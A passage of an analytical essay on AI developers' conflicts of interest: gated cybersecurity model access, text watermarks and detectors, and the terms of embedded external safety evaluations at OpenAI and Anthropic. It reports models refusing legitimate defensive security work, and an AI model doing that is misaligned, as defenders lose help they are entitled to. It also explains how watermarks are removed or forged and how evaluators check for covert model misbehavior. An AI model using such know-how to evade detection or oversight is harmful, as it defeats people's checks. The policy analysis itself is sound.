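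One solution is to check who is asking as well as what they ask for. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters that block legitimate security work, such as analyzing malicious software, and the specialized models in Daybreak Red refuse even less. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as building an attack from several flaws:

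| Option | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose requests that resemble attacks, so Daybreak Blue probably refuses far fewer ordinary defensive requests. But a team that needs help with requests that resemble attacks has to get approval for Daybreak Red and pay its higher price, and governments get no discount.

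Approval brings other burdens. OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak to have physical security keys, and Anthropic by default keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. These precautions are sensible, but they take time to arrange, and a company that first applies during an attack may get an answer too late. A large bank can assign someone to the paperwork in advance, but a small utility may not know it needs approval until a model refuses to help.

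Restricting direct use of Mythos helps to sell Claude Security, which doesn't require the approval that direct use does, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. But the Hugging Face case doesn't suggest that refusals are a sales tactic. Claude Security scans code and wouldn't have analyzed an attack log, so the refusals sent Hugging Face to a free competitor rather than to an Anthropic product. Many other defenders also got frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI responded by loosening its restrictions.

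### Rivals, open models and competition law

Hugging Face could refuse to wait because it had another capable model and the skill to run it. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 is roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If a security firm can offer a similar service with an open-weight model, OpenAI and Anthropic can charge more only to the extent that their models are better. A buyer that needs the strongest model available has less bargaining power.

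Irei (2026), in *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？*, reports that security firms are already building products that work with several models, including open-weight models run on their own computers, so that one developer's refusals don't stop their work. Greg Clark, chief executive of the security company ExtraHop, told her that attackers use whichever model suits them and defenders need the same freedom. Bomey and Sabin note that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft have introduced their own security models.

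Buyers have another reason to keep a second supplier. Forlini writes that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic later restored access, but until then a customer that relied on Mythos 5 alone would have lost that defense, even though neither the customer nor Anthropic had chosen to end access.

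Competition law could matter if a developer kept its best model from rival security firms. US companies are generally free to choose their customers, as *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains. But a dominant company's refusal to deal is illegal when it monopolizes a market by making it harder for rivals to compete. In a typical case, a monopolist controls something its rivals need and either withholds it or sells it on discriminatory terms.

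European law may go further. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU's top court held in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company may sometimes have to give others access to its platform even if they could compete without it. But another law firm, Paul, Weiss, points out that a company can refuse if access would endanger its platform's security. An AI developer would surely make a similar argument about a model that can break into computers.

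Developers' selective access would be hard to challenge under either approach. Several companies sell strong models, so a court might not find any of them dominant. Anthropic and OpenAI also supply CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with them for security customers. The case would be stronger if a developer refused a qualified competitor but approved similar companies that didn't compete with it. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla finds it uncertain how courts should judge a refusal to give access to an AI model, and argues that they should apply a strict standard before ordering access.

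### When companies stopped charging for protection

Microsoft, Boeing and the US credit bureaus each required some customers to pay more for a protection that became free or standard after a disaster.

Microsoft reserved some security logs for customers with its more expensive licenses. Logs record who did what in a computer system, and investigators rely on them to find intruders. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether such features were a profit center. Smith replied that Microsoft was a business and that, apart from its philanthropy, "everything that we do is designed to generate a return", according to ProPublica.

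Two years later, hackers linked to China broke into the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it had paid for the fuller logs, which customers with cheaper licenses did not get. In July Microsoft announced that it would give many more customers these logs at no extra charge, and it began doing so for federal agencies in February 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the attack, recommended in 2024 that cloud companies provide essential logs at no extra charge.

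Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an alert was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors' readings differed. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every plane, but because of a software mistake, it worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display of the readings. Most airlines had not bought the display.

Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. False sensor readings then contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the first crash, partly because a working alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight. US regulators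 required a working alert on every MAX before the plane could fly passengers again. The case is weak evidence of greed, since Boeing never set out to charge for the alert, but it shows how a basic protection can unintentionally end up tied to a paid option.

Credit bureaus are the closest parallel to AI developers that supply both a model and defenses against it. The bureaus collect people's financial records, and a leak exposes those people to identity theft. A credit freeze makes it harder for a thief to open an account in someone else's name, because a new lender can't see the victim's credit report. Before 2018, bureaus in many states could charge a fee, often $5 to $10, to place a freeze. They also had a reason to discourage freezes because they earn money by selling credit reports.

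In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had stolen the personal information of what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. People who wanted credit freezes at all three major bureaus could face three fees because of a failure at one company, which they had never chosen to deal with. Equifax soon waived its own fee. In May 2018 Congress passed a law that made freezes free from that September and required bureaus to place them within one business day of an online or phone request. Bureaus can still sell credit monitoring, but everyone has a free alternative.

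### What a free baseline would cover

These cases support a norm that whoever controls a risky product should include basic protection at no extra charge. The norm is easiest to apply when protecting one more customer costs little. Microsoft already had the logging software, although storing the records cost money. Boeing needed a software correction, and a credit bureau mostly needs to mark a file as frozen. Each AI scan, however, uses expensive computing power. If every scan had to be free, developers would have to pay for unlimited use and would probably respond by running shorter scans.

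As a reasonable baseline, an AI developer would promptly warn any organization its models have attacked and provide the records needed to investigate. Its coding tools should check the code they write for common flaws, because a customer that has paid for working code should not have to buy a separate scan to find an obvious mistake. Developers could still charge for deeper scans and help from engineers. They could also approve hospitals and utilities for security access before an attack, as OpenAI has promised to do for verified government bodies with Daybreak Blue.

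A free product can be poor because nobody pays for its upkeep. Volunteers have to check the reports from Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, while large companies can hire people to do this. Some governments now require developers to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content, but developers may invest little in a tool that exists only to satisfy a law.

A free product can also drive out competitors. During Microsoft's free offer, its sales staff told agencies they could save money by dropping other companies' security tools, which the staff called redundant. ProPublica reported in an article on a US antitrust investigation of Microsoft that the offer displaced some of those suppliers and took business from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. If Microsoft had permanently included all its security tools in the basic license, as the White House wanted, agencies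 would have been better protected at no extra charge, but rival security companies would have found it even harder to sell to them.

A free scanner that works only with its maker's other products could leave customers with fewer suppliers. Free logs are less likely to do this, because any company's tools can analyze them. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing warnings and attack records in a form that competing products can use. A utility, for example, could then get the basic information free and still choose who helps it respond.

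## Detectors of AI-generated content

A developer that sells security tools can gain when people fear AI models, but a good detector of AI-generated content can reduce demand for the developer's own model. Some people use ChatGPT for essays or job applications assuming that nobody will notice, and they would have less reason to use it if somebody could. The developer may therefore be tempted to supply a weak detector, or none at all.

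The developer's conflict of interest matters more for watermark detectors than for classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to tell AI writing from human writing. Any company can build one, so nobody has to rely on the developer. A watermark detector looks for a signal that the developer put into its model's output, and usually only the developer can run it.

### Classifiers and false accusations

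OpenAI released a free classifier on January 31, 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained it on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI model. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing.

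A teacher can't tell from these percentages alone how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on what share of the essays came from AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays did. The classifier would flag 52 of those and 72 of the 800 human essays, so 42% of its flags would be right. If 50 came from AI, it would flag 13 of those and about 86 human essays, so 13% of its flags would be right.

OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on the tool, and withdrew it on July 20, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy. That is enough to explain the withdrawal without a conflict of interest. OpenAI had published the unflattering error rates on the first day, and a detector that flags more innocent students than guilty ones is not worth keeping.

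Commercial classifiers have improved since then, but Brookings, a US research institute, argues that even a false positive rate of 1% is unlikely to be good enough for education. In the example above, that rate would mean accusing eight students who had written their own essays. Still, a school that distrusts OpenAI can buy a classifier from a specialist such as Pangram, which doesn't need OpenAI's help to build one.

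### How a watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) set out the favored-word method. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, a secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the model's vocabulary into favored and other tokens. The model then slightly raises the probability of the favored tokens, so they appear more often than they would by chance. Readers see ordinary text, but a detector with the key can recreate every split and count the favored tokens.

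The detector turns this count into a score,

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary favored at each step, and g is the number of favored tokens in the text. An unmarked text would contain about γT favored tokens by luck. The square root is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how surprising the count is. This is still the standard score for the method, and *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) uses it too.

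Suppose a watermark favors half the vocabulary at each step, and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are favored. An unmarked text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so the z-score is 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. With a threshold of 4, the method's false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000, so a teacher who checked 800 human essays would expect no false positives.

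Short texts are harder. If 26 of 40 tokens are favored, the share is the same 65%, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would do as well. The length needed also rises steeply as the developer makes the signal weaker:

| Share of tokens that are favored | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

Replacing a quarter of the tokens in a text removes almost half of the signal. A token keeps its signal only if both it and the token before it survive, because the detector needs both to recreate the split. About 56% of tokens meet this condition (0.75 × 0.75), so z in the example falls from 4.2 to 2.4. Many watermarks use several previous tokens to set each choice. With three, only 32% of the signal survives and z falls to 1.3.

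Developers now prefer methods that don't favor any words overall. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the company's method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look as random, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can check them against the digits. Likewise, the watermark's key replaces the random numbers that settle close choices between words. The method can leave little trace where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book, so factual passages and computer code carry less of the watermark.

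### The watermark that OpenAI held back

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text but hadn't released it. People at OpenAI had debated the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one, according to the Journal's report as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider said. *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector* says the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Columbia Journalism Review notes that in the summer of 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would develop ways to show users when content came from AI.

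OpenAI knew that it might lose customers if it used the watermark. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But among ChatGPT users, 69% thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The Decoder (2024) concluded that OpenAI was probably worried about its business model.

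OpenAI gave other reasons. It said the watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) added that the company had put audio and visual content first. The company also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help write in a second language.

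The first reason is true but doesn't rule out a release. Most students who copy an essay from ChatGPT won't run it through a translation program first, and a Language Log post predicted that a watermark would catch naive cheaters.

Outside research supports the concern about non-native writers. *Silent Discrimination*, a University of Pennsylvania study by Yangxinyu Xie, used 1,500 essays from an English test for foreign students, with three levels of AI assistance, to show how watermarks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools. This harm differs from a classifier's false accusation because the detector is right that AI was involved. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the whole text will be watermarked, since Claude chose every English word. A student whose English needs only a grammar check may leave no detectable mark. A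 fair rule about AI use would treat the translated essay as the student's own work, but a teacher can't apply that rule from the detector's result alone.

OpenAI had both respectable and commercial reasons to wait. The survey doesn't show which mattered more, and people often say they will leave a product and then stay. But the survey question was about a watermark that a rival did not have, and a company that adopted one alone would lose customers to its competitors. Willison drew the same lesson, arguing that a determined cheat could switch to another company's model, which made the watermark both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

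### SynthID and the position in 2026

Google was already using a text watermark in Gemini, its chatbot, while OpenAI was still undecided. The watermark is part of Google's SynthID system, which also marks images, audio and video. According to Anthropic's explanation of its own watermark, Google's researchers first tested whether users would notice by serving marked text to a portion of Gemini's users, and found no statistically significant difference in how often people gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This answers the worry about quality, but not the worry in OpenAI's survey, because people who want to hide their use of AI don't care whether watermarked text reads well. Google may also have had more to gain from watermarking than OpenAI, since its search engine has to cope with large amounts of AI-written text.

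The companies have since begun to share watermarking technology. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its public tool checks whether an image or recording came from OpenAI. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text method for Claude.

OpenAI built its own text watermark, textGrain, and announced it on October 5. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI is adding it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union. Elsewhere, it is available only to business customers who build on OpenAI's models, and they have to switch it on. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It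 did substantially worse on mathematics.

In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17% (Fan, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). If all 200 AI essays in the earlier example had 25% of their words replaced, the detector would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag eight human essays. Most of its flags would still be right, but it would miss about five in six AI essays.

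These results look worse than the 99.9% figure from 2024, but nobody can compare the two because the earlier figure came without a false positive rate or a text length. The French developer Mistral provides a more demanding benchmark. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, reports that the company's detector catches 91–95% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
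|---|---|---|---|
| Where text carries a watermark | EU by default; optional for business customers elsewhere | Gemini | Supported Claude models, worldwide |
| Who can test text | Approved researchers and expert organizations | No public test | Regulators, media, schools and some others, on application |
| What the public can test | Images and audio | Images, video and audio | Signed labels on files |

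Google has published the code for its text watermark, which lets other developers mark their own models' output. An outsider would also need Google's key to test Gemini's output. Vappingo, an editing company, points out that publishing the code doesn't give anyone access to the private detector for Gemini, and that Google's public check doesn't accept pasted text.

All three companies let the public check pictures or files but not text. OpenAI says it kept its text detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks or give false positives, and its own test results support that explanation. The pattern also fits the commercial motive, since students and job applicants would notice a public text detector more than any other kind.

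OpenAI's choice to mark text by default only in the EU is better evidence. If the company thought a watermark helped users, or had no downside for the company, it would have less reason to limit it to the EU. OpenAI says it wants to learn from real use first, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic's worldwide watermark isn't clear proof of the opposite attitude, because Anthropic says it had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

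### Whoever holds the key

Without the key, an outsider can't tell which tokens were favored, and so can't calculate the z-score. The key holder decides who may run a test and how high a score counts as a match. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes secret keys as simple and powerful but says they centralize verification. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, warns that nobody can independently confirm the provider's result. A student accused of using AI because of a watermark would have to ask the developer to check again.

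Even finding out whether a model has a watermark is hard. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for one by asking it to copy a text and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the model consistently favor certain words, depending on the text just before the choice. The published version of this test found nothing in ten attempts, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. Experiments on an open model showed that a small change in how a developer sets up a watermark can switch it off at exactly the point the test measures, which may explain the result.

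A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable that was missing from two Claude models without watermarks. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some texts more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the other two Claude models and one of them developed a similar shift. More than 13,000 responses were enough for an outsider to conclude that Claude's watermark probably exists, but not to estimate how often its detector is wrong. In August, The Next Web (2026) complained that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or missed watermarks.

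Developers have a real security reason to keep a watermark's key secret. Someone who has it can remove the watermark with a few well-chosen edits or forge it, for example to make a defamatory text look like Claude's work. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector would help such attackers. For one common kind of watermark with two keys, paraphrasing removed the signal in 82% of cases without a detector and 93% with one that answered only yes or no, because attackers could keep trying until the answer changed. Changing 10% of the words removed it in 7% of cases without a detector and 8% with one.

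A detector that showed each token's score was far more dangerous. It raised the success of small edits to 98% and let attackers forge the watermark in about half their attempts. Developers can therefore reasonably refuse to publish the full key, but they have a much weaker case for refusing to provide yes-or-no answers.

Milis and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the developer uses two keys and publishes one. Anyone can test for the mark made with the published key, and an attacker who tampers with that mark leaves the private one unchanged, which reveals the tampering. Their proposal is more persuasive because they did the work at Meta, a developer that it would affect. The developer would still keep some control, since only it could settle a dispute over a forged text.

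### Companies that sell both sides

Some smaller companies sell tools for both producing and detecting AI content. Grammarly and QuillBot help people write and rewrite text with AI, and both offer detectors. Resemble AI clones voices and sells a detector for cloned voices.

QuillBot also has a "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to sound more like a person. A company that offers both a detector and a humanizer can profit from a detector that flags too much, an incentive that a chatbot's developer lacks. If honest students check their essays before handing them in, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 1% sends five times as many worried students to the humanizer. The company may also be tempted to make its detector go easy on text from its own humanizer, so that the humanizer looks effective. These incentives are not evidence that such a company cheats, but they are reasons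 to test its detector. An outside tester should include text that the company's own tools have rewritten, and compare the results with those of a rival's detector.

Resemble AI has a better claim to expertise because a company that makes cloned voices can produce unlimited examples for training a detector and knows what its own system gets wrong. As with security tools, that advantage shrinks when another developer's model produced the fake.

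World ID certifies that people are human instead of detecting AI-generated content. Sam Altman co-founded the project and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. If nobody has registered that code before, the person receives a digital credential, which they can use to prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving their name. Altman also leads OpenAI, whose models make it easier to run convincing fake accounts, and World ID becomes more valuable as those accounts spread.

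The conflict of interest is personal, since OpenAI doesn't sell World ID, but its structure is similar to the one in security. It may be harder to manage, because a rule that applied only to products sold by AI developers would miss it. There is also a good case for World ID, because detectors get worse as models write more like people, and a credential doesn't depend on how well a model writes. But the credential proves only that a human holds the account. That person can still post text from ChatGPT or rent the credential to someone who will. The Orb also collects biometric data that people can't change if it leaks, which is why Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting it there in March 2024.

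### When the law requires a detector

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool that detects images, video and audio made by their own systems. A later amendment delayed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The act does not cover text, so it does not affect the use of ChatGPT that OpenAI's survey suggested was most at risk.

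Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable way and to make it detectable, as far as technically feasible. The law allows extra time for systems already on the market. A code of practice that sets out how to comply has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic and other large developers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents the company's restricted text detector as part of its commitments under the code. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the code as eventually requiring developers to offer free detection to everyone in the EU.

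These rules partly resolve the conflict of interest. OpenAI had a watermark ready in about 2023 but first introduced one for ChatGPT users in October 2026, in the only region where it cites a legal duty to do so. Better technology may explain part of the delay. But a law that binds every major developer also removes the concern raised in the 2023 survey, because customers who dislike watermarks can't avoid them by switching from ChatGPT to Claude.

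The rules don't determine how good the detectors will be. A developer can comply by using a weak signal, and users won't see the difference between a watermark that needs 178 tokens for detection and one that needs 1,600. Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit the signal's strength, since a stronger one generally leaves a model less freedom in choosing its words. Teachers and editors get most of the benefit of detection, so a developer weighing that benefit against this drawback will tend to choose a weaker signal than they would.

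The EU law sensibly makes allowance for what is technically feasible. Fake product reviews and social media posts do a lot of damage, but most are so short that a watermark detector would either miss many of them or wrongly flag many texts written by people. Other gaps are harder to defend. For example, on several older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, the watermark may not work reliably if a business customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

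False positives also accumulate when each developer supplies its own detector. A teacher checking an essay for five developers' watermarks has to run five tests. If each test wrongly flags 1% of human writing, about 4.9% of honest students will fail at least one, or 39 of the 800 in the earlier example. At Mistral's rate of 0.1%, four would. Each developer can truthfully report a low error rate, but none is responsible for the higher combined rate the teacher faces.

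Compulsory supply works better for images than for text, because OpenAI and Google already share an image watermarking method and the public can use the tools. The free baseline for security products has a similar strength, because attack records are useful whichever company's software reads them. For text, developers would have to agree on a common test or publish part of their keys, as Milis and colleagues propose. Neither the California act nor the restricted detectors of 2026 achieve that.

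The rules are weakest against open-weight models. Most text watermarks work by changing how a program picks each token, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove that step. Even if the large companies comply fully, people will still be able to download a free rival without a watermark, like the one OpenAI asked its users about in 2023. The companies therefore have a continuing reason to keep their own watermarks faint, and people who want to hide their use of AI can switch to an open-weight model.

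## Evaluation services and who controls the verdict

A teacher who wants to test an essay for a watermark depends on the company that holds the key. People who want to know whether an AI model is safe similarly depend on its developer, because the developer holds the model, its training records and the logs of its behavior. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but for anything more they need the developer's permission, which usually comes with conditions.

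Even an honest, competent evaluator can give a misleading verdict if the developer controls who does the evaluation, what they examine, who pays them or what they may publish.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Testing tool that a developer owns | Customer | Customer, within what the tool can test | Customer, unless the tool is free | Customer |
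| Paid contractor | Developer | Both, by contract | Developer | Both, by contract |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer | Both, by negotiation | Varies | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions |
| Government institute | Government | Institute, within the access it gets | Taxpayers | Institute |

### Tests that the developer runs, owns or buys

A developer's own staff can see everything, and their verdicts sometimes hurt the company. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra accompanied a delay in its release. But readers can't know about tests the developer ran but didn't report. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI itself argued that third-party assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

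Companies that test AI models themselves before using them may rely on a testing tool owned by the models' developer. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* describes an open-source tool that 130,000 software developers used to stress-test models from every major provider. One of those providers then announced plans to buy it. The new owner would decide which tests to add and which to run by default, and could favor those that its own models pass. Because the tool is open source, anyone can read the tests and keep a separate copy, so crude favoritism would be easy to spot. But if the owner never writes a test for some weakness, users may not think to look for it.

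Contractors are one step further removed from the developer. Irregular, whose misconfigured test machines let Anthropic's models reach real companies, works for several competing developers. This gives it a reputation to protect, since a rival would notice if it evaluated OpenAI too leniently, but also a reason to keep each client happy.

The choice of contractor can distort a result even when every contractor is honest and competent. Suppose ten firms could estimate how often a model obeys dangerous instructions. The true rate is 10%, but the firms' methods differ, so their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, a developer would get 10% if it picked a firm at random, but about 5.4% if it knew whose methods gave the lowest estimate and picked that firm.

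Clients may also ask for the wrong tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. Curi partly blames marketing, because some of today's tests grew out of efforts to advertise new models.

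### The promise of employee-like access

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Some of the worst dangers may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and many of these dangers depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

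Even an outside evaluator with good technical access could face tight limits on what it publishes. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities and risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But METR (2026) began its post with a warning that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to remove bad news. Still, a communications team exists to protect the company's image, and readers can't tell what an evaluator left out because it knew that such a team would review the text.

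In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could in principle read internal messages, follow a model through training and ask engineers about their concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

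In the autumn, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the resulting report raised concern about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. The assessment gives an idea of what outsiders can publish after a closer look at a developer, including findings that don't favor it.

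METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that has called for slower progress, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets could give the same one. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot examine it.

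METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This improves on the June arrangement because readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, or only as far as they trust METR.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with four organizations.

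| Evaluator | What it examines | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | The public, for released models; a board committee, in full |
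| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks on site from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

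OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before giving outsiders access to sensitive information. But it could use the same power to turn away a persistent critic, and the published terms don't mention a right to appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

Payment is the easiest part of these arrangements to defend. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Curi reports that METR has said it takes no funding from the leading developers. An evaluator that takes no fee could still lose future access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI would have to grant access again.

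The most careful of Apollo's terms cover conversations with employees, which are among the main reasons for evaluators to work inside a company. Under the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

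This rule works badly for the most useful kind of remark, which tells an evaluator about a problem that left no records. It still has some justification, because employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. Employees also have to be on an approved list to speak with evaluators. If others approach the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. That would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

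When Transluce publishes, OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's version usefully bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both organizations can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the deal. With these rights, secrecy has consequences for the developer, since a report that lists nine refused requests would embarrass OpenAI even if every refusal had a good reason.

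The more worrying restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, where Apollo argues some of the gravest dangers may arise. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its testers, the public wouldn't learn that from Transluce's report.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings and hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's staff and executives fail to settle. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI that grades the company on its legal commitments, counts only two Foundation directors out of 11 who don't also sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards owe duties to the Foundation's mission and to the company's investors, so the committee's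 independence in a dispute depends on which directors sit on it.

Goodfire's researchers study the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would, but it gives the public little evidence for checking OpenAI's claims.

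Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners without being forced to. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from September. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired were also worried that it was retreating. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The terms support his account on this point, though people whom a company has fired may judge it harshly.

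### Apollo's complaint

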